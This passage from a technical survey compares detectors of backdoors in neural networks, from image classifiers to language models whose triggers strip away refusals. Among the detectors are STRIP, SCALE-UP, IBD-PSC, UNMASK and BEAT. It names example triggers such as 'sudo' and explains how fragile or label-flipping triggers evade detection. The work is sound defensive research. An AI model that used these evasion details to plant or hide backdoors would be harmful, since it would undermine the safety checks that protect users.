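The ramp function from the first section behaves the same way. The gradient at a clean input predicts an average shift of zero, but the true average shift grows from 0.30 when x₂ has noise of 0.1 to 1.8 when the noise is 1. It approaches 2 for very strong noise, because about half of the draws land beyond the ramp and raise the output by 4, while the rest leave it unchanged.

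Gradients can still help if the defender computes them at noisy images. Erichson and colleagues did this and recorded, for each pixel, the largest value over all classes and color channels. In their example, the pixels with large values were those of the trigger patch. The noise had evidently moved the input to places where the backdoor affects the gradient.

### Noise inside the network

No large independent rerun of noise titration has appeared, but newer detectors apply the same idea deeper in the network. Ren and Li (2024), in *ProP*, add Gaussian noise with a variance of 10,000 after the activation function at every layer. They feed in arbitrary inputs and count how often each class wins. At this noise level the counts no longer depend on the input. Clean models spread their answers over several classes, while backdoored models chose the target class almost every time. Ren and Li summarize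 the counts as

benign score = (1 − p_max) × (s_rest / s_all)

where p_max is the largest class's share of the answers, s_all is the standard deviation of all the shares, and s_rest is the standard deviation without the largest. A low score is suspicious. Clean models averaged between 0.305 and 0.576 on three datasets, and backdoored ones between 0 and 0.099 across five attacks. Ren and Li report detecting every attack, with a threshold that they set empirically.

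If a clean model splits its answers 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, s_rest is zero, so the formula oddly gives it the same score of zero as a model that always gives the same answer. The score also depends on the size of the network. In backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs, it was 0.003 with nine convolutional layers but 0.253 with six. Ren and Li give no scores for clean networks of those sizes, so it is hard to say whether 0.253 is suspicious.

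*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* reports the largest test of this kind. For most architectures, its detector feeds random vectors into the head (the network's final layers), averages the probability of each class over them, and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. The detector flagged 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and 2.11% of 426 clean ones, and took about 13 milliseconds per model.

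These figures are much stronger evidence than the titration study's results from 40 models. However, the researchers first used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the kind of noise, the statistic and the threshold for each architecture. The detection rate depended heavily on the kind of noise. With uniform noise, the detector caught 99.1% of backdoored ResNet-18 models and 62.5% of backdoored EfficientNet models. With Gaussian noise, it caught 81.3% and 96.8%, respectively.

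The basic version also assumes one target class. Some attacks give each original class its own target, so no single class stands out. For these attacks, and for those that keep the correct labels, the researchers compare the model's whole response profile with the average profile of known clean models. On attacks with correct labels, this comparison caught 86 of 88 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean ones.

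### Searching for the worst perturbation

Random noise seldom points in the direction that matters most, so other detectors search for that direction. Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, use universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a model's label for most images when added to them. A backdoored model already has one such pattern, its trigger, so Zhang and colleagues expected it to be easier to fool. They measure this with

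attack difficulty = E / S

where E is the perturbation's energy, meaning the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, and S is its fooling rate, the share of images whose label it changes. A pattern with an energy of 400 that fools 80% of images has a difficulty of 500.

Cassandra builds the pattern by taking small steps toward the nearest decision boundary (the border between regions with different labels), one batch of clean images at a time. It stops when the pattern changes the model's label for 80% of the images, or after a set number of rounds. It builds two patterns this way, each with a different size limit. A second neural network receives both patterns, a crop of the highest-energy window in each, and the two difficulties. Zhang and colleagues trained this network on models already labeled clean or backdoored.

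They tested the detector on 900 MNIST models and on two collections of traffic-sign models from TrojAI, the US program whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. They trained it on four-fifths of each collection and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 94.4% on MNIST, 92.5% on the 200 models of Round 0, and 92.0% on the 1,000 models of Round 1, compared with 76.6%, 67.5% and 74.0% for Neural Cleanse. It took about 560 seconds per model, far longer than titration. It also worked well on unfamiliar triggers on MNIST, with at least 90% accuracy when trained on one trigger type and tested on the other.

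On Round 0, the perturbation patterns alone gave an accuracy of 85.0%. Adding the attack difficulty, which measures how easily the model was fooled, raised it to 92.5%, or three more correctly classified models out of 40 in each test set. Most of the information was in what the perturbation looked like, so these results are weaker evidence about overall sensitivity than they seem.

Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) tested the premise more directly in *Odyssey*. They trained 3,460 models, about half of them clean and the rest backdoored using 47 trigger patterns and several ways of assigning target classes. They measured each model's margin, the average distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. For a linear classifier, this distance is the gap between two logits divided by the length of the gap's gradient, so a steeper gradient gives a smaller margin. The table shows the average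 margins, including those for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale pictures of clothing.

| Models | Clean | One target for all classes | A different target for each class | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI Round 0 | 5.73 | 3.44 | – | – |
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.270 |

Backdoored models with a single target class always had smaller average margins than clean models, though the difference on CIFAR-10 was only 3%. With the other two arrangements, backdoored models had larger average margins than clean models on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Edraki and colleagues suggest that in these cases the triggered images act as a regularizer, smoothing the decision boundary. Some backdoors therefore do not make a model more sensitive overall.

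They found a more consistent difference in the directions of the shortest paths to the boundary. In backdoored models these directions are more alike from one image to the next, so that one direction works for many images. Their detector looks for it as follows:

1. Take a small batch of clean images, 40 per class in the main tests.
2. For each image, estimate the direction of the shortest path to another class.
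3. Add up these directions, rescale the sum to a fixed length, and add it to every image in the batch.
4. Repeat from the new positions until half the batch is misclassified, or for at most ten rounds.
5. Add the final perturbation to the remaining clean images, and call the model backdoored if at least half of them are misclassified.

Unlike Cassandra, this detector does not learn from example models. It was 98.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, 86.4% on MNIST and 85.3% on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST it wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, while on Fashion-MNIST it flagged no clean models but missed 18% to 29% of backdoored ones, depending on the arrangement of targets. It used the same perturbation length and cutoff on both datasets, and the cutoff was apparently too strict for MNIST and too lenient for Fashion-MNIST. On TrojAI's Rounds 0 and 1, its accuracy was 85.0% and 83.4%, somewhat below Cassandra's.

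Some older perturbation tests have done badly when other researchers tried them. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) describes a detector that optimizes perturbations starting from random noise images. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* tested this detector on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models and reported a true positive rate of 7.3% and a false positive rate of 9.1%. A detection counted only if the method also named the right target class, which lowers the true positive rate. The evaluation did not rerun noise titration, Cassandra or Odyssey.

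Separate evidence suggests that worst-case searches can find the trigger itself. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) searched for image perturbations against a smoothed version of one TrojAI model. Some of the perturbed images showed clear backdoor patterns, and the original model put all of those in the target class. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies of this link used only convolutional networks. It also reports that defenses that work well on those networks are much weaker on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

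### A newer version, and an attempt at a proof

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRODO, a detector that starts from images outside the training distribution, such as heavily distorted photographs, which a clean model should classify with low confidence. TRODO changes each image within a fixed limit to raise the model's highest class probability as far as possible, then averages the increase over all the images. A large average increase suggests a backdoor, because a small change should not make a clean model confident about such an image.

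Mirzaei and colleagues built a benchmark with 320 models, half of them clean, for each of five datasets and two arrangements of targets. With a single target class, average accuracy was 90.7%, but it fell to 79.4% without clean training images. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of starting images. For CIFAR-10 models, it was 96.8% with photographs of similar objects and 78.7% with pictures of clothing.

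They also prove a theorem, for linear models and a simplified two-layer network, meant to explain why backdoors raise sensitivity. If a model is trained on n clean examples and m examples with a trigger t added to the input, then by this theorem the average length of the gradient grows at least in proportion to (m/n)‖t‖.

The linear case is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose clean inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The correct weights have length 1 and ignore the trigger's direction, and the attacker wants an output of 1. With r = m/n and T = ‖t‖, least squares gives

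weight along the trigger = rT / (1 + r + rT²)

and divides all the other weights by 1 + r. For small triggers, the weight does grow in proportion to rT. But with r = 0.05 it peaks at 0.11 when T is 4.6, and then falls, because a longer trigger needs less weight to produce the same output. Even at the peak, the whole gradient has a length of 0.96, compared with 1 for the clean model. The triggered examples have taught the model to rely a little less on everything else. In this example the backdoor makes the model less sensitive overall, and the theorem's bound fails for long enough triggers. It therefore can't serve as a general reason to expect backdoored models to be more sensitive.

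### Which clean models to compare with

A model's response to noise depends on more than whether it has a backdoor. Erichson and colleagues found that a clean ResNet-18 has a steeper titration curve early in training than later on, so an undertrained clean model could look suspicious. Training with noise added to the images also makes models less sensitive to noise. The accuracy of Edraki and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector fell from 98.7% to 84.6% when they tested it on 160 clean and backdoored models trained this way.

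Adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case perturbations to make it resist them, causes more trouble. On TrojAI's Round 3, whose models were trained this way, the Odyssey detector was only 61.1% accurate. Edraki and colleagues attribute this partly to having only five images per class. In the benchmark of Mirzaei and colleagues, adversarial training reduced TRODO's average accuracy for single-target attacks only from 90.7% to 87.3%, but that of MM-BD, an earlier detector, from 79.3% to 62.1%. A vendor might use adversarial training for legitimate reasons, so a defender can't treat it as a sign of tampering.

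The table shows how each test was calibrated.

| Test | What the researchers used to set it up |
|---|---|
| Noise titration | One clean model per network and dataset, plus backdoored models, to choose σ |
| Noise at every layer (ProP) | Scores of clean and backdoored models, to choose a threshold |
| Random vectors into the head | 85 clean and 485 backdoored models |
| Universal perturbations (Cassandra) | Four-fifths of a labeled collection, such as 800 models for TrojAI Round 1 |
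| Dominant direction (Odyssey) | Clean images, a perturbation length and an error cutoff |
| Out-of-distribution images (TRODO) | A clean surrogate model, to set the perturbation limit and the threshold |

Ideally, the clean reference models would share the suspect model's architecture, data, augmentation and length of training. Someone who has only downloaded the model often doesn't know these details, and someone able to train a similar model might not need to download one. The defender also needs more than one reference model to measure how much clean models vary.

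An organization that hosts many models can rank them against each other instead of relying on a trusted threshold, if the models are similar enough for their scores to be comparable. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* tested this on mixed collections of clean and backdoored models. With 10 backdoored CIFAR-10 models among 100 clean ones, average precision was between 91% and 100%, depending on the architecture. (Average precision is 100% when every backdoored model ranks above every clean one.)

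## Why triggered inputs resist perturbation

The noise tests in the last section examine a whole model, usually before anyone relies on it. Once the model is in use, the defender has to judge each input as it arrives. Several detectors do this by looking for the opposite signature, a prediction that stays the same when the input is altered, often drastically. For example, if a classifier reads every sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, the rest of the sign hardly matters, so altering it should not change the prediction. With a clean photograph of a stop sign, enough alteration should change the prediction.

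### Why the two signatures are compatible

In many of the earlier tests, backdoored models looked more sensitive than clean models, yet here triggered inputs look less sensitive than clean inputs. Both can be true because the measurements start from different points. Noise titration starts from clean images or pure noise, where the backdoor is inactive, and measures how easily the model starts predicting the target class. A test of a triggered input starts well inside the target class and measures how hard it is to change that prediction.

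The ramp function from the first section, f = x₁ + 4·clip(10(x₂ − 0.6), 0, 1), has both properties. Suppose x₁ is 0 and the model picks the attacker's class whenever f is above 2. The clean input then scores 0, the triggered input scores 4, and the label changes at x₂ = 0.65. Noise in x₂ with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the clean input's label in 6.7% of draws and the triggered input's label in 0.02%. Without the backdoor term, the same noise would never change a label. The backdoor therefore makes the clean input's label easier to change with noise, but the triggered input's label is still much harder to change than the clean one's.

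The triggered input is steadier because it lies farther from the point where the label changes (0.35 compared with 0.15). Poisoned training encourages this larger distance by rewarding the model for giving the target label to every image with the trigger, whatever else the image contains. Training doesn't guarantee the larger distance, because the attacker has some control over where the ramp lies.

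The run-time tests need a perturbation strong enough to change a clean input's label but too weak to push every input into the target class. Noise titration used noise strong enough to drive even clean images into the target class. At that level, the model would consistently classify both clean and triggered images as the target class, so a test for stable labels could not tell them apart.

### Entropy around an input

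A triggered photograph of a dog is almost identical to the clean photograph, which the model labels "dog". One might therefore expect a small change to knock it back into the dog class. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, tested this idea and found the reverse. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image many times, record the label of each noisy copy, and compute the entropy of the labels:

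W = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of copies that the model puts in class k. W is 0 if every copy gets the same label, and with ten classes it reaches its maximum of 2.30 when all ten labels are equally common. Suppose that of 250 noisy copies of a clean image, the model labels 150 "shirt", 75 "coat" and 25 "dress". The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so W is 0.90. If the model gives 249 of 250 noisy copies of a triggered image the target label and the remaining copy another label, W is 0.03.

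Grosse and colleagues used 250 copies per image because W changed little with more. Their triggers were small patterns in the lower right corner of images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, W was much lower for triggered images than for clean ones, particularly at small σ. W stayed high when they pasted on a pattern that had not appeared in training, so a patch steadied the predictions only if the network had learned it.

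Predictions were steadier under perturbation when the trigger was more effective. Across 17 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between a trigger's success rate and the average W was −0.77. On Fashion-MNIST, where each original class had a different target, the correlation was −0.58 across 79 network-target pairs.

To see how well W separates the two cases, Grosse and colleagues trained three clean networks and nine backdoored ones in each of two settings. They computed W for a batch of clean images and for a second batch whose images had a working trigger, an unused pattern or nothing added. They then used the Levene test to check whether the two sets of W values had the same spread. The AUROC for recognizing the working triggers was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST.

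These figures are for batches in which every image carries the same trigger. The AUROC could be lower for a defender who screens images one at a time. The CIFAR-10 networks were also only about 60% accurate on clean images, because the researchers stopped training early to avoid overfitting. When a network has low confidence in its predictions on clean images, noise tends to change those predictions, which makes triggered images easier to spot because their predictions stay the same.

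The same experiments produced two counterexamples. The first involves universal perturbations, the patterns that Cassandra searches for, which play no part in a model's training. When Grosse and colleagues used them in place of triggers, the AUROC was 0.56 on Fashion-MNIST, which is close to guessing, and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the test ranked the batches almost exactly backward because W varied more among perturbed images than among clean ones. Unlike a typical trigger, a universal perturbation can send different images to different classes, so it need not create a steady region.

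The second counterexample is more damaging to any claim about the model. For each class, the trigger search in Neural Cleanse produces a pattern that forces that label. The researchers ran the search on both clean and backdoored networks and pasted the patterns onto test images. The Levene test flagged every pattern as a backdoor, including those from clean networks. Each pattern also forced its label on every training image, although the search had used none of those images.

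Low entropy therefore indicates that something in the input dominates the prediction, whether or not anyone planted it. This may be enough for a filter, since an input with a pattern that forces a label is probably an attack of some kind, but it does not establish that the model is backdoored.

### STRIP: blending with other images

The best-known test of this type uses other images instead of random noise. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, assume that a trigger works on any image and still works when a second image covers it faintly. Their test has five steps:

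1. Set aside some clean images.
2. Blend the incoming image with N of them, chosen at random.
3. Run the model on each blend and compute the entropy of its class probabilities.
4. Average the N entropies.
5. Flag the incoming image if the average is below a threshold.

If y is the probability that the model assigns to class i for blend n, the score is

H = (1/N) Σₙ (−Σᵢ y log₂ y)

The defender can set the threshold from clean images alone. Gao and colleagues found that clean scores roughly follow a normal distribution, so they fit one to the scores and set the threshold at the percentile that matches the desired false positive rate. In one CIFAR-10 test, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a false positive rate of 1% gave a threshold of 0.28. All 2,000 triggered images scored below it, the highest at less than a hundred-millionth of a bit.

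With N = 100 and the same false positive rate, STRIP also detected every triggered image in a second CIFAR-10 test and in one on German traffic signs. On MNIST, it missed 1.85% of digits with a small white square and none with a heart-shaped trigger. For the traffic signs, ten blends were enough to separate triggered from clean images perfectly. The check took about 6 milliseconds, on top of the 4.6 milliseconds the model needed for an ordinary prediction.

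STRIP's entropy measures how unsure the model is about each blend, although researchers and users describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. W measures how much the label varies between copies. If a model labels half the blends "cat" and half "dog", each with complete confidence, STRIP's score is 0, the most suspicious value possible, but W is 0.69. STRIP works on clean images only if blending makes the model unsure, which depends on how the model was trained.

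This may be one reason for a weakness that Liu, Khreishah and colleagues (2022) report in *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TROJDEF)*. STRIP did well on the network its inventors had built, but its accuracy became unstable when the architecture, the training settings or the trigger changed, and in some combinations it failed completely. Their own test, TrojDef, goes back to random noise, whose strength the defender can adjust. It starts from the difference between the shares of the two most common labels among the noisy copies. If ten copies split five, three and two among three classes, the difference is 0.2, while a split of nine to one gives 0.8. TrojDef missed fewer than 0.5% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1% in nearly all their experiments. The researchers were comparing STRIP with their own replacement for it, but later comparisons also found large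 gaps in what STRIP detects.

Gao and colleagues also conclude that a model is very likely backdoored if its prediction for an input stays constant under blending. The patterns that Neural Cleanse made for clean networks show why this does not follow.

### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixels

STRIP needs the model's class probabilities, which many online services don't provide. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, introduced a test that needs only labels. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cuts off anything above the maximum, and counts how often the label stays the same:

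SPC = (scaled images with the original label) / (all scaled images)

If the label stays the same when the pixel values are multiplied by 3 and 5 but changes at 7, 9 and 11, the score is 0.4. The test flags images with scores above a threshold. It assumes that a trigger works at least as well when it is brighter, which earlier work on patch triggers had suggested.

Guo and colleagues first compared a clean CIFAR-10 model with backdoored ones as they brightened the pixels of test images. In the backdoored models, average confidence in the original label fell for clean images but stayed fairly steady for triggered images, whereas in the clean model it fell for both. The steadiness must come from what the backdoored models had learned, since the clean model was tested on the same kinds of images.

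Across six attacks, SCALE-UP averaged an AUROC of 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.905 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.758 and 0.745 for STRIP. Some classes are naturally steadier than others under scaling, so a second version of SCALE-UP adjusts the score for the predicted class, using 100 clean images from each class. This raised the averages only to 0.933 and 0.909.

Guo and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, scaled triggered images keep the target label as the number of poisoned training examples approaches the number of clean ones. An attacker would normally poison a far smaller share of the training data, so the theorem has little relevance to realistic attacks, and the evidence for the test comes from the experiments.

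The cutoff at the maximum pixel value limits the method. On a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying by 3 turns every value above 0.33 into 1, and multiplying by 11 does the same to every value above 0.09. Most of a bright photograph soon turns white. A white-square trigger on a light background then disappears, and the backdoor may no longer activate. Conversely, multiplication doesn't change a clean image made up only of pure black and pure white, so that image gets the most suspicious score.

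### IBD-PSC: multiplying the weights

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, avoid the cutoff by leaving the image alone and amplifying the model. Their test uses batch normalization, a common step in image networks that rescales activations:

b = γ × (a − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

The network learns γ and β in training. The defender makes five amplified versions of the model by multiplying both by 1.5 in the last k of these layers, the last k + 1, and so on. The suspicion score is the average probability that the five versions assign to the label the original model chose. The test flags the image if the score exceeds 0.9.

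For example, if the five probabilities are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, the score is 0.97 and the test flags the image. If they are 0.80, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the score is 0.33 and the image passes.

To choose k, the defender amplifies one more layer at a time until the model misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images. This is a sensible way to set the perturbation strength because it doesn't require any triggered images. The test assumes that triggered predictions persist beyond the level at which clean predictions become unreliable. It requires access to the weights, some clean images (100 in the main experiments), and a network that uses batch normalization, which language models generally don't.

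As Hou and colleagues amplified more layers of a clean CIFAR-10 model, its confidence fell at almost the same rate for clean and triggered images. In three backdoored models, confidence fell only for the clean images. Their test had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on CIFAR-10 for each of the seven attacks in the main comparison.

### Clean images of the target class

A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly on one group of clean images. If a backdoored model's predictions tend to shift toward the target class under perturbation, a clean image from that class may keep its label for the same reason a triggered one does. Hou and colleagues measured the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 separately for this class and the others. In the table, BadNets uses a fixed patch, Blend overlays a faint picture on the whole image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and ISSBA computes a different, nearly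 invisible pattern for each image.

| Attack | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.7% | 29.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Blend | 54.3% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| WaNet | 76.7% | 28.1% | 69.2% | 8.2% |
| ISSBA | 93.9% | 20.7% | 17.2% | 0.6% |

SCALE-UP wrongly flagged most clean images of the target class under all of these attacks. IBD-PSC did much better overall, but under WaNet it still flagged 69.2% of them. If the target class were "speed-limit sign", a filter with this error rate would reject most genuine speed-limit signs. Under WaNet, IBD-PSC also flagged 8.2% of the clean images in the other nine classes. If all ten classes were equally common, it would wrongly flag about 14% of all clean images, about half of them from the target class, even though its AUROC for the same attack was 0.984.

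The pattern doesn't fit the theory behind IBD-PSC very well. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that amplifying a single layer enough sends every input to the target class. If the amplified models behaved this way, clean images of the target class would all keep their label and the test would flag them. Under the BadNets attack, it flagged almost none of them. Their predictions shifted toward classes that are hard to learn, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. The theorem evidently doesn't describe the moderate amplification that the test uses.

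### UNMASK: hiding one word at a time

Brightening works on images but not on text, so tests for language models change words instead. If a trigger determines the answer, hiding any other word should have little effect, and hiding the trigger should have a large one. Finding the word with the large effect also locates the trigger.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector called UNMASK on this idea. Most language models write one token at a time, but a masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, predicts all of them at once, and fills them in over many steps. It is also trained to predict blanks anywhere in the prompt. A defender can therefore hide a prompt token and immediately see how the predictions for the whole answer change.

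UNMASK gives each prompt token two scores. The first is its influence. The defender hides the token and measures how much the predicted distribution changes at each of 128 answer positions. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The influence is the average of the five largest changes, because averaging over all 128 would dilute the effect of a trigger that controls only a few words.

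Influence alone would also flag ordinary words that matter. In a request for a poem about whales, hiding "whales" changes the answer a great deal. The second score therefore measures how poorly the token fits its surroundings:

independence = m / (m + c)

Here c is the model's probability for the token when the rest of the prompt is visible, and m is its probability when the entire prompt is hidden. Suppose m is 0.001 for both "whales" and an out-of-place trigger. If the context raises the probability of "whales" to 0.2, its independence is 0.005. If the context lowers the trigger's probability to 0.00001, its independence is 0.99. UNMASK multiplies each token's influence by its independence, so if both tokens have an influence of 3, "whales" gets 0.015 and the trigger gets 2.97. The prompt's score is the highest product among its tokens.

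Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 backdoored models, covering two attacks and four model families. One attack puts "sudo" at the start of the prompt, and the other inserts rare tokens such as "kerfuffle" at random positions. For each model they used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts without the trigger, so differences in topic could not help the detector. At a false positive rate of 5%, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts on average. They also adapted seven defenses from other kinds of model. The best of these, a filter that flags prompts containing tokens to which the model assigns low probability, caught 54.8%. An adapted version of STRIP caught at most 7% in any setting of the "sudo" attack.

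Neither score was reliable alone. In one setting, where the backdoor makes the model insert chosen content, influence alone had an AUROC of 0.503. Local sensitivity was therefore no better than guessing there until it was combined with independence, which measures how odd the word is. For one group of models under the second attack, independence alone caught only 66% of triggered prompts, while the product of the two scores caught 99%. Most of the triggers in the main tests were conspicuously odd, which favors this combination, but UNMASK also caught backdoors with "please", "given" and "function" as triggers in a smaller test.

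The timing of the measurement also matters, because the trigger's influence fades as the model fills in its answer. In three backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested, the influence peaked within the first eight of 128 steps for 86% to 99% of prompts, and by step 16 it had fallen to 2% to 7% of its starting value. Once the attacker's words are in the answer, the model can continue from them without the trigger. UNMASK therefore measures influence before the model has written anything, which also lets the defender block a prompt early. The check took 0.09 to 0.95 seconds, while writing one full answer took at least five times as long.

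### BEAT: attaching the input to a request the model refuses

Many language-model backdoors remove the model's safety training when the trigger is present, so the model complies with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The output the attacker wants is different for every request, so there is no single target answer to look for. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the disappearance of refusals, which tend to sound alike.

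Their detector, BEAT, reverses the roles of the input and the perturbation. The defender chooses a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, called the probe, and adds the unknown input after it. An ordinary input leaves the refusal in place. A triggered input removes it, because the trigger works on whatever text surrounds it. BEAT needs only the model's replies:

1. Send the probe alone ten times and keep the first ten words of each reply.
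2. Send the probe followed by the unknown input ten times, and again keep the first ten words.
3. Convert each reply into a vector that represents its meaning.
4. Pair the replies from the two groups so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible.
5. Flag the input if this average distance exceeds a threshold.

Suppose refusals are at distance 0 from each other and 0.8 from a compliant reply. If the added input turns seven of the ten refusals into compliant replies, the best pairing has an average distance of 0.56. Longer samples made detection slightly worse, because models give varying reasons for refusing.

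Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo with three kinds of trigger, and on five models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning. BEAT's average AUROC was above 0.996, and it caught every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of 5%. Three older detectors averaged below 0.9 across all settings. BEAT also detected jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, with an average AUROC above 0.96. So an alarm from BEAT, like a pattern found by Neural Cleanse, may have a cause other than a planted backdoor.

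BEAT depends on the backdoor affecting refusals. Consider a model that classifies reviews and has a backdoor that changes "negative" to "positive". If the defender attaches a triggered review to a harmful request, the model still refuses, so the distance stays near zero and the input passes. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure with EmbedX, an attack that flips labels without affecting refusals. A defender could design a different probe for label changes, but would first have to guess what the backdoor does. UNMASK avoids this guess because it measures any change in the answer.

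### Triggers that the perturbation destroys

All these tests work only if the trigger survives the defender's changes to the input. In the ramp example, blending a triggered input (x₂ = 1) equally with a clean one (x₂ = 0.5) gives x₂ = 0.75. The ramp ends at 0.7, so the backdoor stays fully on. If the attacker moves the ramp to between 0.9 and 1.0, the same blend switches the backdoor off, and the triggered input behaves like a clean input blended with another.

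Some image triggers are fragile in this way because they depend on the whole image. WaNet's trigger is a slight warp, which is hard to recognize once an unwarped image is blended over it. ISSBA's pattern is specific to one image, and blending changes that image. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 from two comparisons. In the physical attack, the trigger is a patch whose position and appearance can vary.

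| Trigger | STRIP (Guo and colleagues) | SCALE-UP, no clean data (Guo and colleagues) | STRIP (Hou and colleagues) | SCALE-UP (Hou and colleagues) | IBD-PSC (Hou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.931 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Physical attack | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.884 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| Faint picture (Blend) | – | – | 0.453 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.469 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
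| Separate pattern for each image (ISSBA) | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.364 | 0.942 | 1.000 |

STRIP detected patch triggers well but did no better than chance on the others. IBD-PSC did well on all of them, probably because it doesn't alter the image and so can't damage the trigger. SCALE-UP's result for WaNet differed greatly between the two comparisons, although both used CIFAR-10 and ResNet classifiers. Hou and colleagues ran the official code with its default settings, so the lower figure may be closer to what a defender would get without tuning.

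A trigger can also depend on the input's true class. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to classify seven kinds of object as "horse" when a patch was present. The patch worked on 98.2% of images from those seven classes but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. This backdoor needs evidence of the original class as well as the patch, and blending in another image can remove that evidence. The entropies of triggered and clean images still had visibly different distributions, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender without triggered examples could not rely on STRIP to detect the attack.

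In text, a trigger can be a sentence's grammatical structure, which a probe added in front of the sentence may disturb. Against such a backdoor, BEAT's AUROC fell to 0.937 with one probe and recovered to 0.965 with three. Trigger phrases pose a related problem for UNMASK, because hiding one token leaves the rest of the phrase visible. Its AUROC was still at least 0.949 in all 16 settings that Wang and colleagues tried with multi-token triggers.

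When a perturbation destroys the trigger, the label may change back to the true class, which makes the triggered input less steady than a clean one. STRIP's AUROC of 0.364 for ISSBA suggests that this happened. A defender could raise it to 0.636 by flagging the least steady images instead of the steadiest, but the same rule would reduce the AUROC for BadNets from 0.931 to 0.069. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to choose between the two rules in advance.

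## Curvature and out-of-distribution inputs

Some checks for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs use gradients, and others use curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes from one point to the next. These checks do not depend on how a trigger responds to perturbation.

### Three kinds of curvature

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of a function's second derivatives. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

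where g is the gradient. Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature along one principal direction. The largest eigenvalue therefore gives the sharpest upward curvature, and the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of all the eigenvalues. L is usually a loss, the number that training tries to reduce.

Researchers take these derivatives with respect to the input, the weights, or the final features (the activations that enter the network's last layer), and the results can be quite different. For example, a network with one input x, one feature h = 2x and one score z = 0.5h gives the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With the loss log(1 + eᶻ), the second derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p). The curvature with respect to the input, the feature or the last weight is p(1 − p) times the square of the rate at which z changes with that variable. That rate is 1 for the input, 0.5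 for the feature and h for the last weight.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| Curvature with respect to the input | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.00005 |
| Curvature with respect to the feature | 0.049 | 0.026 | 0.00001 |
| Curvature with respect to the last weight | 0.79 | 1.68 | 0.018 |

As x increases from 1 to 2, the input and feature curvatures fall by almost half while the weight curvature doubles, so a finding about one kind of curvature may not hold for another.

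The weight Hessian is also by far the largest of the three matrices, with about 125 trillion entries for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights. Researchers avoid building it by computing products Hv, much as they do with the Jacobian. If the entries of v are randomly +1 or −1, the average of vᵀHv is the trace of H.

### Gradient-based detectors

Two well-known OOD detectors, ODIN and GradNorm, use only first derivatives. ODIN changes each input slightly in the direction that makes the model more confident of its prediction, then scores the input by the resulting confidence. According to *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), this widens the gap between familiar inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, and OOD ones. The same paper introduces GradNorm, which takes the gradient, with respect to the last layer's weights, of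 the divergence between the model's class probabilities and a uniform distribution, and sums its absolute values. This sum tends to be larger for familiar inputs.

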